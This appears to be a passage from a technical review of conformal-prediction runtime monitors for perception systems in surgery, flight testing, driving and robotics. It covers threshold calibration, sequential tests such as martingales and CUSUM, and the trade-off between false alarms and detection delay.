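The procedure returned no threshold in four to seven of 14 simulation experiments, depending on the limits. This is partly because Podolinsky and colleagues paired each false-alarm limit with the highest detection target they could certify in at least half the experiments. Whenever the procedure returned a threshold, the false-alarm limit and the detection target both held on new runs of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those experiments and the detection target in 57% to 90%.

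A refusal can mean either that the score is too weak or that the sample is too small. On a real robot, each experiment had only 12 to 14 successful runs for calibration, which was too few to certify any detection target together with a false-alarm limit in at least half the cases. Engineers can tell which problem they have from the measured rates on the calibration data. If a threshold meets both limits there but fails the tests, more data may be enough. If no threshold meets both limits, the score probably has to change.

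### One threshold or one for each severity

An overall limit on missed failures can conceal bad performance on mild corruption, as a surgical monitor illustrates. *Beyond Uncertainty* used a network that outlines surgical instruments in video from inside the body. An outline counted as a failure if its overlap with the true outline was less than 75% of the total area covered by the two.

The monitor computes 22 features for each frame, in under half a millisecond:

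- Seven describe the network's confidence, such as its average certainty over the pixels it labels as instrument.
- Six describe the shape of the outline, including its area and the number of separate pieces.
- Five measure how much the outline has changed since earlier frames.
- Four measure image quality: brightness, sharpness, contrast and glare.

A classifier built from decision trees combines the features into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score is a learned estimate of failure, not a conformal p-value, so the classifier needs examples of failures for training as well as calibration. The calibration problem is still the same because it depends only on how the scores rank the failures.

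The test video had 825 frames from three operations. The study corrupted each frame in six ways (Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, motion blur, and changes in brightness, contrast and JPEG compression), each at five severities, which gave 24,750 corrupted frames. To check that the monitor detects failures and not just corruption, the study tested the score on the corrupted frames alone. The score separated failed from correct outlines with an AUROC of 94.6%, compared with 59.4% for the network's own uncertainty.

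Part of that result still comes from recognizing severity, because severe corruption causes more failures. Within a single severity level, the AUROC was between 81% and 86%.

The study then set thresholds for a 10% miss limit, first one for all frames and then a separate one for each severity.

| Severity | Failures missed with one threshold | Failures missed with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
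| 1 | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| All | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The single threshold met the limit overall but missed half the failures at severity 1. The average doesn't show this because mild corruption causes few failures. Given the miss rates in the table, severity 1 can account for at most about 11% of all failures.

Separate thresholds evened out the misses but raised the false-alarm rate on corrupted frames from 17.6% to 34.2%, and at severity 1 from 12.8% to 58.7%. The two limits conflict here again. In the shifted-normal model, the AUROC of 80.7% at severity 1 corresponds to a shift of only 1.2, where limiting misses to 10% of failures causes false alarms on about 52% of correct frames. The study concludes that alarm rates for single frames are too high for direct clinical use.

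Separate thresholds also require the monitor to estimate severity in use. The severity of every frame was known in the experiment, but a camera in an operating theatre doesn't measure how badly smoke has blurred the image. Mild corruption needs the most sensitive threshold, so if the monitor misclassified a mildly blurred frame as severely blurred, it would apply a less sensitive threshold and could miss a failure on that frame.

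One alternative is to group frames by a property the monitor can measure. *Beyond Uncertainty* used three groups based on sharpness for clean frames. If the failures in each group are exchangeable with new failures there, the miss limit holds for each measured group, even if the groups match the true severities poorly. However, each group needs enough failures of its own. Five groups with a 10% limit and 95% confidence require at least 29 failures each, or 145 in total.

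Frames from the same operation resemble one another, so the study describes its coverage as "empirical rather than certified". Three operations are also a small sample, and all the corruptions were artificial. The gap between severities may differ in size at other hospitals, but its cause, an average dominated by severe cases, does not depend on these details.

### Thresholds chosen by F1 or an ROC curve

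Many engineers choose the threshold that maximizes F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. F1 sets no limit on misses, and the threshold that maximizes it depends on how common failures are in the test data. In the shifted-normal model with a shift of 2, the best-F1 threshold is about 0.20 if half the inputs are failures, and the monitor misses 12% of them. If only 1% of the inputs are failures, the best threshold drops to about 0.007 and the monitor misses 68%. A team that tuned F1 on a balanced test set and a team that tuned it on ordinary driving could end up with very different monitors from the same score.

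Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, compared a threshold chosen for the best F1 score with a conformal threshold. Their monitor converts each camera image into a vector and detects an event, such as a robot reaching its goal, when that vector is close enough to the vector of a reference image. The conformal rule finds the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames where the event truly occurred, then sets the threshold from the ranks of these distances. With a 10% limit, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of detecting every such frame in a new run. This guarantee covers whole runs, so it is stricter than a 10% miss rate for single frames.

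In a simulated driving task, replacing the best-F1 threshold with the conformal threshold raised the detection rate for reaching a goal from 83% to 93% and lowered precision from 87% to 79%. It made almost no difference for entering a zone around an obstacle, where the detection rate fell from 94% to 92% because the best-F1 threshold was already slightly more permissive. Maximizing F1 can therefore give a low miss rate by chance, but it doesn't guarantee one.

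Another rule picks a point on the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for a classifier that declines to answer when its uncertainty passes a threshold, and chooses the threshold at which the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most. The rule treats one percentage point of misses as being as bad as one point of false alarms. In the shifted-normal model, it places the alarm line halfway between the two means, so at a shift of 2 the monitor misses 16% of failures and raises false alarms on 16% of normal inputs.

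The rule can also make a system unavailable much of the time. On ImageNet photographs, the classifier of Kumar and colleagues declined to answer about half the time at baseline and up to 63.4% of the time under simulated rain. On three-dimensional laser scans, the share ranged from 13.5% under mild corruption to 46% in heavy rain. Kumar and colleagues call these rates adaptive because they rise with severity, but do not report how many wrong answers the chosen threshold lets through. The method guarantees that its sets of possible labels contain the right one at a chosen rate, on data exchangeable with the calibration set, but this guarantee doesn't cover the threshold for declining.

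### P-values computed against unsafe examples

Some monitors compute the p-value against known failures instead of normal inputs, which reverses its meaning. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes one for test pilots, who fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only approximately. The monitor is meant to signal the pilot to abort a quarter of a second before the aircraft becomes unsafe.

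In the simulated manoeuvre, the pilot applies the rudder for one second in one direction and then one second in the other. Each simulated flight used different aircraft parameters, and a flight became unsafe when its sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The simulation ran until it had produced 50 unsafe flights, and it recorded the aircraft's state a quarter of a second before each failure.

At runtime, a linear model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its last three states. The score is the squared distance from the prediction to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so dangerous states have low scores. With N unsafe examples, the p-value is

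$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unsafe examples that score at least as high as the new state}}{N + 1}.$$

A state that resembles the failures scores low, so many unsafe examples score higher and p is large. A small p means the state is less like a failure than nearly all the known failures. The monitor therefore alerts the pilot when p is at least ε, which here is the limit on misses. With ε = 0.05, a state with p = 0.03 would raise an alarm in an ordinary OOD monitor but not in the flight-test monitor.

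| | OOD monitor | Flight-test monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference examples | Normal inputs | Unsafe flights |
| Alarm | p ≤ ε | p ≥ ε |
| ε limits | False alarms | Misses |
| Effect of raising ε | More alarms | Fewer alarms |

Feldman and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten sets of 50 unsafe flights and tested each monitor on 500 new ones. The miss rate stayed below ε throughout. Their score raised fewer false alarms than most alternatives, but a simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, raised even fewer. That simpler score needs an explicit definition of danger that the monitor can check in flight, which is not always available.

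The monitor uses the same 50 unsafe flights to compute the score and to calibrate it, which normally makes calibration scores misleadingly extreme. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem in a setting where a person watches a robot and stops it whenever its behaviour looks unsafe. The method scores each unsafe example by its distance to the nearest other unsafe example, so it doesn't need to set any failures aside for calibration. This is useful when there are only a few dozen failures.

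The miss limit applies to aircraft drawn from the same range of parameters as the simulated ones. If the real aircraft lies outside that range, its failures may not resemble any of the 50. The p-value could then stay low as the aircraft approaches a failure, and the pilot would read it as a sign of safety. An ordinary p-value computed against normal flights would be more likely to fall and raise an alarm, because it does not depend on the failure resembling an earlier one.

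## From single frames to continuous operation

A false-alarm rate that looks low for one image can be too high for a monitor that runs all day. The braking system of Cai and Koutsoukos receives 20 images a second, or 72,000 an hour. If the monitor tests each image separately, an hour of normal driving will produce 72,000 × ε false alarms on average, which is 3,600 at ε = 0.05 and 72 at ε = 0.001.

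Reducing false alarms to one per 100 hours would require an ε of 1 in 7.2 million. Since no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), the monitor would also need more than seven million calibration inputs to raise any alarm at that threshold.

Slower systems have the same problem on a longer time scale. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) monitored a small water-treatment plant in 10-second steps and set the false-alarm limit to 0.001 per step, which they calculate as roughly one false alarm every three hours.

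### Why false alarms come in bursts

Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so their p-values are correlated. A road sign that the scoring function handles badly stays in view for a second or more and can raise an alarm on every frame. This correlation changes the spacing of the alarms but not their expected number, because expected values add up whether or not the frames are independent. If the 72 false alarms per hour at ε = 0.001 come in bursts of 20 frames, the driver is interrupted three or four times an hour on average, though some hours have no interruptions and an hour of low sun has dozens.

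A common remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row, but this is much less effective when frames are dependent. If frames are independent and ε = 0.05, three given frames in a row all raise false alarms with probability 0.05³, which gives about nine triple alarms an hour. If neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the second and third almost always agree with the first, so the rule removes hardly any of the 3,600 alarms.

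### Combining the p-values in a window

Waiting for three alarms also discards information, since a p-value of 0.06 counts for no more than one of 0.9. Fisher's method uses the sizes of all the p-values. It multiplies the w p-values in a window to get a product t, then converts the product into a single p-value:

$$p_{\text{window}} = t \sum_{i=0}^{w-1} \frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}.$$

If three frames in a window each have a p-value of 0.1, the product is 0.001 and the combined p-value is 0.032. At ε = 0.05, the window raises an alarm even though none of the frames would on its own.

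The formula is correct only if the p-values are independent. If the three frames are identical, the method counts the same evidence three times, and the monitor raises a false alarm whenever the shared p-value is below about 0.12. The false alarm rate is then 12% instead of the nominal 5%, and it rises to 24% with 16 identical frames.

Even unrelated images cause some dependence if the monitor compares them with the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values of any two normal inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). That is tiny, but it has the same sign for every pair. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every new p-value comes out slightly too small, and the error builds up as Fisher's method combines more of them. For m test inputs and a large calibration set, the true false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% test approaches

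$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1 + m/n}}\right).$$

With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the false alarm rate is 20.5%, and it approaches 50% as that ratio grows. A window of 16 frames with a calibration set of 2,040 gives only 5.1%, so for short windows the similarity between frames is the bigger problem. Pooling an hour of frames and testing them against the same calibration set would give 39%, even if the frames were independent.

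One way around the resemblance between frames is to score the window as a unit. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) does this with windows of 16 video frames, using a network trained to recognize how the order or speed of a normal clip was altered. The clip might run at double speed, in reverse, with its frames shuffled, with only its second half reversed, or unaltered. The nonconformity score is the network's error in predicting the alteration, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar footage. This can expose a camera that has frozen on one image. Each frame looks normal by itself, but shuffling identical frames leaves the clip unchanged, so the network cannot tell the shuffled clip from the original.

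The calibration set contains one randomly chosen window from each of 13 drives, so the windows are independent if the drives are. With only 13 windows, the p-value cannot fall below 1/14, or about 0.07. The monitor therefore repeats the test 20 times, each time with a random alteration and a new draw of calibration windows, and combines the 20 p-values by Fisher's method.

The proof of the false-alarm limit assumes these 20 p-values are independent. But all 20 come from the same new window, so a normal clip that the network handles poorly can produce small values in every round. Kaur and colleagues also acknowledge that a guarantee for a sequence of windows would require a new calibration set for each window. That is too slow for real-time use, so they reuse the same sets. In a test with a larger calibration set, the average false-alarm rate matched ε.

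They tested the monitor on simulated drives in which rain, fog, snow or darkness gradually increased, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal windows. In fog, the first alarm came in the first window that counted as OOD. At night, it came 1.4 windows later on average. In the same comparison, the autoencoder method of Cai and Koutsoukos took 33 windows in fog and 73 at night, and its AUROC in fog was about 52%.

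The threshold in this test makes delays hard to interpret. A monitor that flagged 5% of windows at random would raise its first alarm after 19 windows on average. One of the other detectors had a delay of 19.7 windows in fog, which is no better than chance. At 20 windows a second, a 5% false-alarm rate also produces one false alarm per second on average.

A later version, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024), combines the p-values from all the sliding windows in a recording and limits false alarms for the recording as a whole. It tests several ways of combining them, including the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows. This method is valid however the p-values depend on one another, but with 100 windows, at least one needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less to raise an alarm at 0.05.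 Averaging the p-values doesn't require such a low value in any single window, but the normal windows earlier in a long recording then mask a fault near its end.

### Conformal test martingales

A window has a fixed length, but fog may build up over two seconds or two minutes. A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence without a fixed window, and it tends to grow when small p-values keep arriving.

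Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes it as the capital of a gambler who bets that the p-values are not uniform. The gambler starts with 1 and multiplies the capital by f(p) after each frame. The bet is fair if f averages 1 over all p-values between 0 and 1, because the expected capital then stays at 1 on normal data. The power martingale uses

$$f(p) = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \kappa p_i^{\kappa - 1},$$

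where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

The monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches a level c. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens on normal data is at most 1/c, however long the monitor runs. A level of 100 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, whereas a single-frame test with ε = 0.01 allows false alarms on 1% of normal frames.

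In the normal-curve illustration, a shift of one standard deviation gave a median p-value of 0.159. If every frame had exactly that value, the capital would grow by a factor of 1.254 per frame and reach 100 after 21 frames. For a shift of two standard deviations, the median was 0.023, so the capital would grow by a factor of 3.3 per frame and reach 100 after four frames. A single-frame test at ε = 0.01 would raise no alarm in either case.

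Real p-values vary, which speeds up the growth because a few tiny values add more than the large ones take away. At a shift of one, growth at the average rate reaches 100 in about 11 frames.

The best κ depends on the degradation, which engineers don't know in advance. The mixture martingale avoids the choice by averaging over all values:

$$M_n = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \kappa p_i^{\kappa - 1}\, d\kappa.$$

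A bet can also target p-values that are too large. Vovk divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, counts how many past p-values fell into each, and bets more on the fuller bins. On 740 records of staff absences, where large p-values were too common, the martingale built from these bets ended at 100.5. The same approach could detect a blur that makes images look more normal than normal ones. Neither the power martingale nor the mixture is designed to do this.

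Without the +1 in the p-value formula, a p-value can be 0, which makes f(p) infinite and lets a single frame trigger an alarm at any level. With the +1 and 99 calibration inputs, one frame multiplies the capital by at most 5 when κ = 0.5, so the capital takes at least three frames to reach 100. With 2,040 inputs, the maximum factor is 22.6, and it takes at least two frames.

Ville's inequality also requires each p-value to be valid given all the earlier ones. A fixed calibration set does not ensure this, and Hennhöfer and colleagues call the martingales they plot using such a set "illustrative processes". Vovk meets the requirement by ranking each new score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random, so the comparison set grows with every frame.

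But the comparison set then absorbs degraded frames too. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives a formula that separates the contributions from before and after the change. Suppose 1,000 normal frames come first and every degraded frame scores higher than all of them. The first degraded frame has a p-value of at most 0.001, but the hundredth can have any value up to 0.09 and the thousandth any value up to 0.5. A monitor of this kind therefore has to raise the alarm early, before too many degraded frames enter the comparison set.

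Neither version solves the problem of similar frames. Both assume that normal inputs are exchangeable, and successive video frames are not.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

A martingale's value falls close to zero over a long period of normal operation. On normal frames, the power martingale with κ = 0.5 shrinks by a geometric average of about 18% per frame, so after one minute at 20 frames a second it is down to about $10^{-100}$. If degradation with a shift of two then begins, the martingale takes about 167 frames, or more than eight seconds, to reach 100, whereas it would need three or four frames if it started from 1.

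Two older procedures from industrial quality control solve this by allowing the evidence to start afresh at any frame. The CUSUM procedure compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches c. The monitor only has to store one number, which it updates by

$$C_n = f(p_n)\,\max(C_{n-1}, 1).$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the ratios to all earlier values instead of taking the largest:

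$$R_n = f(p_n)\,(R_{n-1} + 1), \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

Both procedures control the average time between false alarms. Vovk proves that, on normal data, the expected number of frames before the first alarm is at least c. In the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the gambler adds 1 to the stake before every frame and all the bets are fair, so the expected capital after n frames is n. The capital is at least c when the alarm sounds, so on average at least c frames must have passed. CUSUM uses the largest of the ratios that Shiryaev–Roberts adds up. The largest ratio never exceeds the sum, so CUSUM cannot raise its first alarm earlier, and the same limit applies.

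The level c therefore means different things in different procedures. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) compares their detection delays on wine-quality data using levels of 100 for the plain martingale, 10,000 for CUSUM and a million for Shiryaev–Roberts. At 20 frames a second, 10,000 frames last about eight minutes and a million about 14 hours.

A target of one false alarm per 100 hours corresponds to c = 7.2 million. With 999 calibration inputs and κ = 0.5, each frame multiplies the CUSUM value by at most 15.8, so six sufficiently strange frames in a row can raise it to c. A single-frame test with the same target would need about seven million calibration inputs.

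The guarantee is conservative for CUSUM because it is derived from a procedure that raises alarms more often. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) suggests simulating normal data to find the c that gives the desired frequency of false alarms. For video, the simulation must reproduce the similarity between frames. Replaying recorded normal drives does this, but drawing independent p-values does not and would make c too low.

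Hennhöfer and colleagues' software includes both procedures, along with a martingale that mixes many starting times and still limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. All three methods assume that normal conditions stay the same, although weighted martingales can allow for some changes.

### The rain experiment

Cai and Koutsoukos tested martingale monitors on their simulated braking system, using the same 2,040 calibration images. In 108 of the 200 braking episodes, the precipitation setting stayed within the training range, and in the other 92 it rose past that range's limit of 20.

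The first of the two monitors tested uses a variational autoencoder, which can rebuild an image in many slightly different ways. It produces N versions of each frame, computes a p-value for each from its reconstruction error, and combines the p-values in a mixture martingale. It then keeps a running sum of the martingale's logarithm, subtracting a constant δ at each frame and never letting the sum fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a level τ. This resembles CUSUM, but the limit on the average time between false alarms does not apply because the monitor subtracts a tuned constant.

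The second monitor uses the distance-to-centre score. It computes the mixture martingale over the last N frames and raises an alarm when the martingale's logarithm exceeds τ. Cai and Koutsoukos use a sliding window because they expect an uninterrupted martingale to keep growing on normal video, where frames are correlated.

| Monitor | N | δ | τ | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Average delay (frames) |
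|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.9 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.8 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.3 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.6 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Distance to centre | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 15.1 |
| Distance to centre | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 20.9 |
| Distance to centre | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 14.4 |
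| Distance to centre | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 17.8 |
| Distance to centre | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 12.0 |
| Distance to centre | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 13.3 |

Neither monitor missed any of the 92 degraded runs. Cai and Koutsoukos count the detection delay from the frame where the rain setting passed 20, and it averaged between 0.6 and just over 1 second. At its initial speed, the car covers about 26 metres in a second. The delay depends on that choice of starting point. The rain increased gradually, so 18 frames after passing 20 the setting had risen by only 2 to 9 points.

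The false-alarm counts are harder to rely on. Cai and Koutsoukos chose δ and τ by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, and they report results on the same episodes they used for the search. The sample is also small for estimating the false-alarm rate in continuous operation. A typical run lasts seven seconds, so the 108 normal runs total less than 13 minutes of driving. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms in that much new driving, the true rate could be as high as 14 an hour, at 95% confidence.

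The martingale's values suggest that the p-values were far from independent. With a window of 20 frames and τ = 16, one normal run raised an alarm, which means the martingale had reached nearly nine million if the logarithm is natural. With independent, uniform p-values, at most one window in nine million would reach that level, and the normal runs contained only about 15,000 windows. This probably happened because the frames resemble one another, though the missing +1 in the p-value formula may have contributed.

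Cai and Koutsoukos justify the window by assuming that the camera is much faster than the changes in the scene, so frames within a window differ mainly by random noise. That may make the frames exchangeable with one another, but the guarantee also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration images. For example, ten nearly identical frames of an unusual road sign are exchangeable with one another, but all ten have small p-values.

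Computing time rules out some settings. With N = 20, the autoencoder monitor took 75 milliseconds per frame on the test computer, longer than the interval between frames. The distance-based monitor was fast enough at any window length, and with a window of 20 frames it also had the shortest delays.

### Calibrating on whole runs

Engineers can handle dependence between frames by treating each complete run as one calibration example. They record n normal runs and use the largest score from each as the calibration set. In a new run, the monitor raises an alarm at the first frame whose p-value against these n maxima is at most ε. The ranking argument then applies to runs, so the probability of a false alarm during a normal run is at most ε, however closely its frames resemble one another.

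The guarantee is now per run, and it requires runs to be exchangeable. A monitor calibrated on five-minute drives will raise more false alarms on an hour-long drive because there are more chances for a high score. With hour-long runs and ε = 0.01, the monitor averages at most one false alarm per 100 runs. This is also about one per 100 hours if each run stops at its first alarm and that alarm comes near the end. Calibration takes at least 99 normal runs, which is a lot of driving but far easier to collect than seven million independent images.

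*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot remotely, and the typical failure was a dropped cable. The monitor is a network trained on normal runs to predict the robot's next camera images and joint readings. Its score is the network's uncertainty, smoothed over 50 time steps to remove brief spikes.

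The threshold came from seven normal runs, with a false-alarm limit of 15%. Seven runs cannot support a limit below 12.5%. Over 32 random splits of the normal data, the monitor passed 88% of normal runs and flagged 95% of failed ones. An autoencoder's reconstruction error, calibrated the same way, flagged only 46% of failures and passed 81% of normal runs, below the 85% target.

With so few runs, the results vary widely. The standard deviation for normal runs was 17 percentage points. Ward and colleagues also point out that worn hardware, different operators or drifting sensors would make later runs differ from the calibration runs.

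A single alarm line for the whole run has to be high enough for its most difficult normal moment. In the cable task, uncertainty rises whenever the robot tries to grasp something, so a line that tolerates grasping is too lenient while the arms are idle. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use a line that changes over time:

$$\zeta_t = \mu_t + b_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful calibration runs at step t and $b_t$ is a margin. The margins are wide enough that, under exchangeability, a new successful run crosses the line at any point with probability at most α. This suits robots that repeat a task in roughly the same order. In open-ended driving, the hundredth second of one trip has little in common with the hundredth second of another.

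Results are considerably lower when alarms are also judged by their timing. In one set of simulated tasks, a score based on the distance to the nearest normal examples had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and successful runs) of 76%. On a measure that also accounts for timing, it got 63%. On unfamiliar tasks, the two figures were 64% and 52%. Park and colleagues report that their own score, learned from successful and failed runs, raises alarms close to when the failure begins.

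### Calibrating on the first fault

Engineers can also use whole runs to limit misses, by calibrating on the first perception failure in each run. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, applied this method to a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The test runs could include rain, snow or darkness. A perception failure was an error of more than 1.3 metres in the distance from the centre line or more than 7 degrees in heading.

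The controller makes two plans at every step. One continues the task using the camera, and the other reaches a safe state using only sensors that still work when the camera fails. For the aircraft, the safe state is a standstill. Both plans begin with the same action, so if an alarm comes at the next step, the aircraft can continue with the second plan. This keeps it safe as long as the alarm comes no later than the first fault.

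That condition simplifies the statistics. Scores within a run are dependent, but the scores at the first fault of separate runs are not. The engineers collect these scores and set the threshold to catch nearly all of them, as in the miss-limit calibration for single failures. With k recorded faults and a chosen risk δ, the probability that a new fault occurs before any alarm is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

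The bound gets weaker if new faults differ from the recorded ones. To keep the two similar, Sinha and colleagues collected the calibration runs with the same controller and triggered the fallback at the first true fault, which the simulator can identify.

Calibration used 100 runs and testing used 900. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, with almost no false alarms even when the bound was 5%. With the bound at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would have ended off the runway without it.

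The autoencoder score worked well here because bad weather sharply degraded both the images and the position estimates. Under this method, the aircraft cannot resume the task after an alarm, so a false alarm ends the task for the rest of the run, even if the score returns to normal a second later.

### Delay against false alarms

For a single image, a higher threshold gives more detections and more false alarms. In continuous operation, a monitor that misses one foggy frame may catch the next, so a higher threshold gives a faster alarm but more false ones.

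The normal-curve illustration shows the size of this trade-off. The table assumes 20 independent frames a second and unlimited calibration data. The single-frame delay is the average wait for the first p-value below the threshold. The CUSUM delay, for κ = 0.5, is about ln c divided by the logarithm's average growth per frame.

| Average time between false alarms | Method | Delay at shift 1 | Delay at shift 2 | Delay at shift 4 |
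|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Single frames | 70 s | 3.5 s | 0.1 s |
| 1 hour | CUSUM | 1.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.1 s |
| 100 hours | Single frames | 48 min | 59 s | 0.4 s |
| 100 hours | CUSUM | 1.9 s | 0.6 s | 0.2 s |

Combining frames makes little difference for severe degradation, because one or two images are enough to reveal it. For mild degradation, it reduces the detection delay from minutes to seconds. It also allows a much lower false alarm rate with little added delay. At a shift of one, reducing false alarms from one an hour to one every 100 hours adds about half a second to the CUSUM delay, but more than three quarters of an hour to the single-frame delay.

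This advantage is smaller on real video, because 20 similar frames carry less evidence than 20 independent ones. Suppose only two frames a second are effectively independent, and the monitor uses just those. At one false alarm per 100 hours, CUSUM takes about 16 seconds to detect a shift of one and 5 seconds to detect a shift of two. The simulated car in the rain experiment brakes to a standstill in about seven seconds, so the monitor would detect the stronger degradation late in the braking and the milder one only after the car had stopped.

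## Weighing false alarms against misses by cost and response

If no threshold meets both a false-alarm limit and a miss limit, engineers can look for the threshold with the lowest expected loss. To find it, they need the share of inputs that are degraded and the loss from each miss and each false alarm. Both losses depend on what happens after an alarm, so the best threshold ε for a monitor that slows a car can be more than ten times the best ε for one that stops it.

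### The cost formula

Let π be the share of inputs that are degraded, $C_M$ the cost of a miss, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and D(ε) the detection rate. A correct alarm also has a cost, since the car still has to slow down or stop, so $C_M$ is the extra harm from missing a degraded input rather than catching it. The expected cost per input is

$$\pi\, C_M\,(1 - D(\varepsilon)) + (1-\pi)\, C_F\, \varepsilon.$$

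A small increase in ε lowers the first term and raises the second. At the minimum the two changes cancel, which happens when

$$D'(\varepsilon) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\, C_M}.$$

Here D′ is the slope of the detection curve, meaning how many percentage points the detection rate rises for each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate.

In the shifted-normal model, this condition puts the alarm line at

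$$c = \frac{\mu}{2} + \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_F}{\pi\, C_M}.$$

The table gives the results for a shift of μ = 2 when 1% of inputs are degraded.

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Best ε | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 | 44% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 84% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 98% | 2% |

In the last row, the policy with the lowest expected loss interrupts the system on more than half of normal inputs. A designer who gets this result needs a score that better separates degraded inputs from normal ones, or a less disruptive response to alarms.

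Rarity and cost offset each other. If degraded inputs become ten times rarer and misses ten times as costly, the best ε hardly changes.

By the same condition, the monitor should raise an alarm on a single image if the probability that the image is degraded exceeds $C_F/(C_F + C_M)$. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% chance of degradation is enough. In the shifted-normal model, a lower p-value always means a higher probability of degradation, so the monitor can apply this rule with a p-value threshold, even though the p-value is not itself that probability.

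The best threshold depends on how well the monitor's score separates degraded inputs from normal ones, as well as on how heavily misses are weighted against false alarms. If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm and π = 1%, the best ε is 0.003 at a shift of one, 0.016 at two, 0.012 at three and 0.005 at four. When the score is weak, most of the extra alarms from raising ε are false. A strong score already catches most degraded inputs at a low ε, so raising it adds little.

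Engineers who have measured p-values on degraded data don't need the normal model. They can calculate the expected cost at each candidate ε and choose the ε with the lowest cost. This is safer than matching slopes, because a measured curve is uneven and can have the required slope at several thresholds.

### Rare degradation and the meaning of an alarm

An alarm multiplies the odds that an input is degraded by D(ε)/ε. At a shift of three, this factor is about 18 for ε = 0.05 and 75 for ε = 0.01. If 1% of inputs are degraded, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99, so an input that triggers an alarm at either threshold is still more likely to be normal than degraded.

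| Share of inputs degraded | Correct alarms at ε = 0.05 | Correct alarms at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 89% |
| 1% | 16% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 7% |

The lower threshold makes alarms more likely to be correct but raises the miss rate from 9% to 25%. The table also shows that a test set can overstate how reliable alarms will be in use. Engineers often test on data in which half the inputs are degraded, where about 95% of alarms at ε = 0.05 would be correct. On a road where one input in a thousand is degraded, only about 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

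### How people respond to frequent false alarms

The cost formula assumes that every alarm leads to the intended action, which is reasonable for an automatic brake but not for a person. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers in almost all safety-related workplaces set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the alarms are then false, and operators may respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

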